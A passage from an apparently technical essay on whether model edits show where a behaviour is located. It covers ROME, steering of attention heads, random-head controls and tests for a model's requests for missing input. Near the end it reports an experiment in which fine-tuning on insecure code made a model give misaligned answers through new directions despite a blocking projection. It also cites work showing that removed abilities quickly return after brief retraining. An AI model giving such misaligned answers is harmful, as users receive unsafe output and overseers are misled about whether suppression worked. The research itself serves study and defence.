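A ceiling effect limits that comparison, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. The 94.7% therefore probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer and the others. Yet the high scores support the objection, because they mean an edit can override a fact at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success.

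Causal tracing results did predict edit success to some extent in one variant of the task, Fact Forcing. There, the edit has to make the model give the correct answer even with noise on the subject, which closely matches what causal tracing measures. Even so, choosing a fixed early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. A localisation method may therefore help mainly with interventions that resemble what it measures.

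An edit can stop a behaviour even if the edited layer didn't produce it. Suppose layer 10 raises the logit for a request by 4 when the text is missing. Editing layer 20 to lower that logit by 5 on the same prompts stops the request just as well as removing layer 10's contribution. The edit's success shows that layer 20 can affect the reply, but not that layer 20 produced the request.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked what happens when each location gets the best possible edit. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They steered these heads with differences between average activations, then did the same with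 random sets of 16 heads.

The selected heads gave much better results than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence that truthfulness resides in the selected heads than the usual standard would suggest, because the methods for choosing the heads and making the edits used the same activations. Where a probe does badly, the difference between averages is likely to be a poor direction for steering, so the random heads also received worse edits.

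Wang and Veitch therefore trained a rank-1 update for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The update at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as the same kind of training applied to every head, but updates at random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 randomly chosen single heads, and five were as effective as the full set, though none of the five had a high probe accuracy. If the same share held across the model, about 200 heads could each control truthfulness alone.

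The trained update could write only through the chosen heads, but its detector could read the outputs of all 32 heads in the same layer. The result therefore shows that many heads can deliver the response, but not that a single head's own activations contain enough information to determine when to deliver it.

The selected heads also kept a small advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of evaluating the text the model wrote. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have some special connection to what the model "knows", but caution that this advantage is not rigorous evidence of localisation either.

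### A location can be useful without being unique

Someone who only wants to change a behaviour can use an edit that works, even though editing any of 200 other heads would have worked too. The objection applies to the further claim that the behaviour belongs to the edited location.

In Koltcov and colleagues' experiment, an agent edited the mathematical model in three independent runs and found three different solutions: 64 columns of weights in layers 15 and 19, two rows of the table that represents tokens, and the 85 neurons in the last layer. These edits raised the score for matching the reference notation on second-order equations from 0.461 to between 0.551 and 0.590. Random edits of the same size in layers 15 and 19 left it between 0.463 and 0.468. Editing the first run's columns in a random direction gave 0.457.

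These controls show that the direction mattered and that the effect didn't come from disturbing the weights in general. Nobody optimised an edit at random locations, so the importance of location is untested, though the three solutions suggest that it mattered rather little.

The experiment also shows how a metric can mislead. The notation score rose because the edits changed how the model wrote its answers, but the model didn't solve more equations correctly. Similarly, an edit that removes the phrase "Please provide" may leave the model asking for the text in other words.

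Deletion can be better evidence of location than a trained edit, because training can build a new mechanism at the chosen location, while setting weights to zero can only remove something. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting a small number of attention heads can remove particular capabilities. If deleting random heads from the same layers had much less effect, that would suggest the model relied on the selected heads. Other heads could still be involved, since a behaviour can need several parts at once.

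More precise localisation may also predict editing better than causal tracing did. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of whole layers. Its edits to facts were more successful and affected other facts less than those of earlier methods that locate facts before editing them. However, a location may become outdated with further training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines how important components change during such training and finds that gradient-based methods better predict which ones will matter later.

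### Controls for a claim about the missing-input request

Suppose a researcher edits 16 attention heads and the hit rate for missing-input requests drops from 90% to 5%. To claim that the behaviour depends on those particular heads, the researcher has to rule out several other explanations.

Editing any 16 heads might have worked, so the researcher should repeat the edit on random sets of the same size, from the same layers, with the same limit on how far the weights can move. Each random set also needs its own optimisation, with as many attempts as the selected set had. Applying the Steer2Edit formula to random heads would be an unfair test, because the formula gives most of them a tiny edit or none. If the selected heads are no better than random ones, they have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random sets. The same reasoning applies to a small graft of weights.

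Even if edits to many sets of heads can produce the same drop, the selected heads may need a smaller edit or cause less damage to other behaviours. To check, the researcher can adjust every edit until it lowers the hit rate by the same amount, then compare the edits' sizes and the damage they cause. A location that needs a much smaller edit, or where the edit causes much less damage, is special to some degree even if it isn't unique.

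The edit might also have made the model less ready to ask in general. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately helps, but the unedited model's false-alarm rate may already be too close to zero to fall much. Strengthening the selected heads instead can then be more informative. If requests increase on stripped prompts well before they increase on complete ones, the edit works through a gate. If both rates rise together, the heads probably carry only the response. Steering with gradient atoms needs this check too, because its published request rates combine both kinds of prompt.

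The researcher should also test the edited model on related behaviours, including safety refusals, which weakened when Lim and colleagues suppressed an abstention direction. On complete grammar prompts, the researcher should compare the corrections as well as count false alarms.

Finally, the edit might have hidden the behaviour without removing the mechanism behind it. Cloud and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on very few examples restored abilities that researchers had tried to remove from finished models. In one, models quickly relearned a concept after researchers had deleted the neurons most important to it. This suggests that the deleted neurons were not the only place where the models could represent the concept.

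In the insecure-code experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested a version of their method that took its direction from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. After one pass through the training data, 1.0% of the model's answers were misaligned. After a second pass, 9.8% were, even though the projection still blocked the labelled direction. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the same behaviour through new directions. Its rate of insecure code also rose, from 78.8% to 93.6%, so misalignment may have been low after one pass partly because the model had learned less overall. With the directions from GRASP, misalignment was zero after both two and three passes.

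A weight edit needs a slightly different test, because in this experiment the training never stopped and the constraint stayed in place. For the missing-input request, a researcher would first edit the model, then remove any constraint and fine-tune briefly. Almost any model can learn to ask for text from enough examples, so the test needs a comparison model that never had the behaviour. If the edited model recovers the behaviour after 20 examples and the comparison model needs 500 to learn it, much of the mechanism probably survived the edit.

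Retraining the edited model only on stripped prompts could also show which part of the behaviour survived the edit. Suppose the logit for requesting text, relative to giving a correction, is originally +3 on a stripped prompt and −5 on its complete twin. One edit lowers both by 6, to −3 and −11, which suppresses the request but keeps the gate, the 8-point difference between the prompts. Another edit removes the gate and leaves both at −5. After either edit, a model that picks the likelier reply gives a correction on both prompts.

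Suppose that brief retraining raises the logit by 8 on every prompt. The first model's logit rises to +5 when the text is missing and −3 when it is present, so the model asks only when the text is missing, even though its retraining included no complete prompts. The second model's logit rises to +3 in both cases, so it asks every time. Real retraining would not raise the two logits equally, and it might connect the request to a detector that the edit did not change. The comparison model also shows how strong a gate the same 20 stripped prompts can produce without the earlier fine-tuning.
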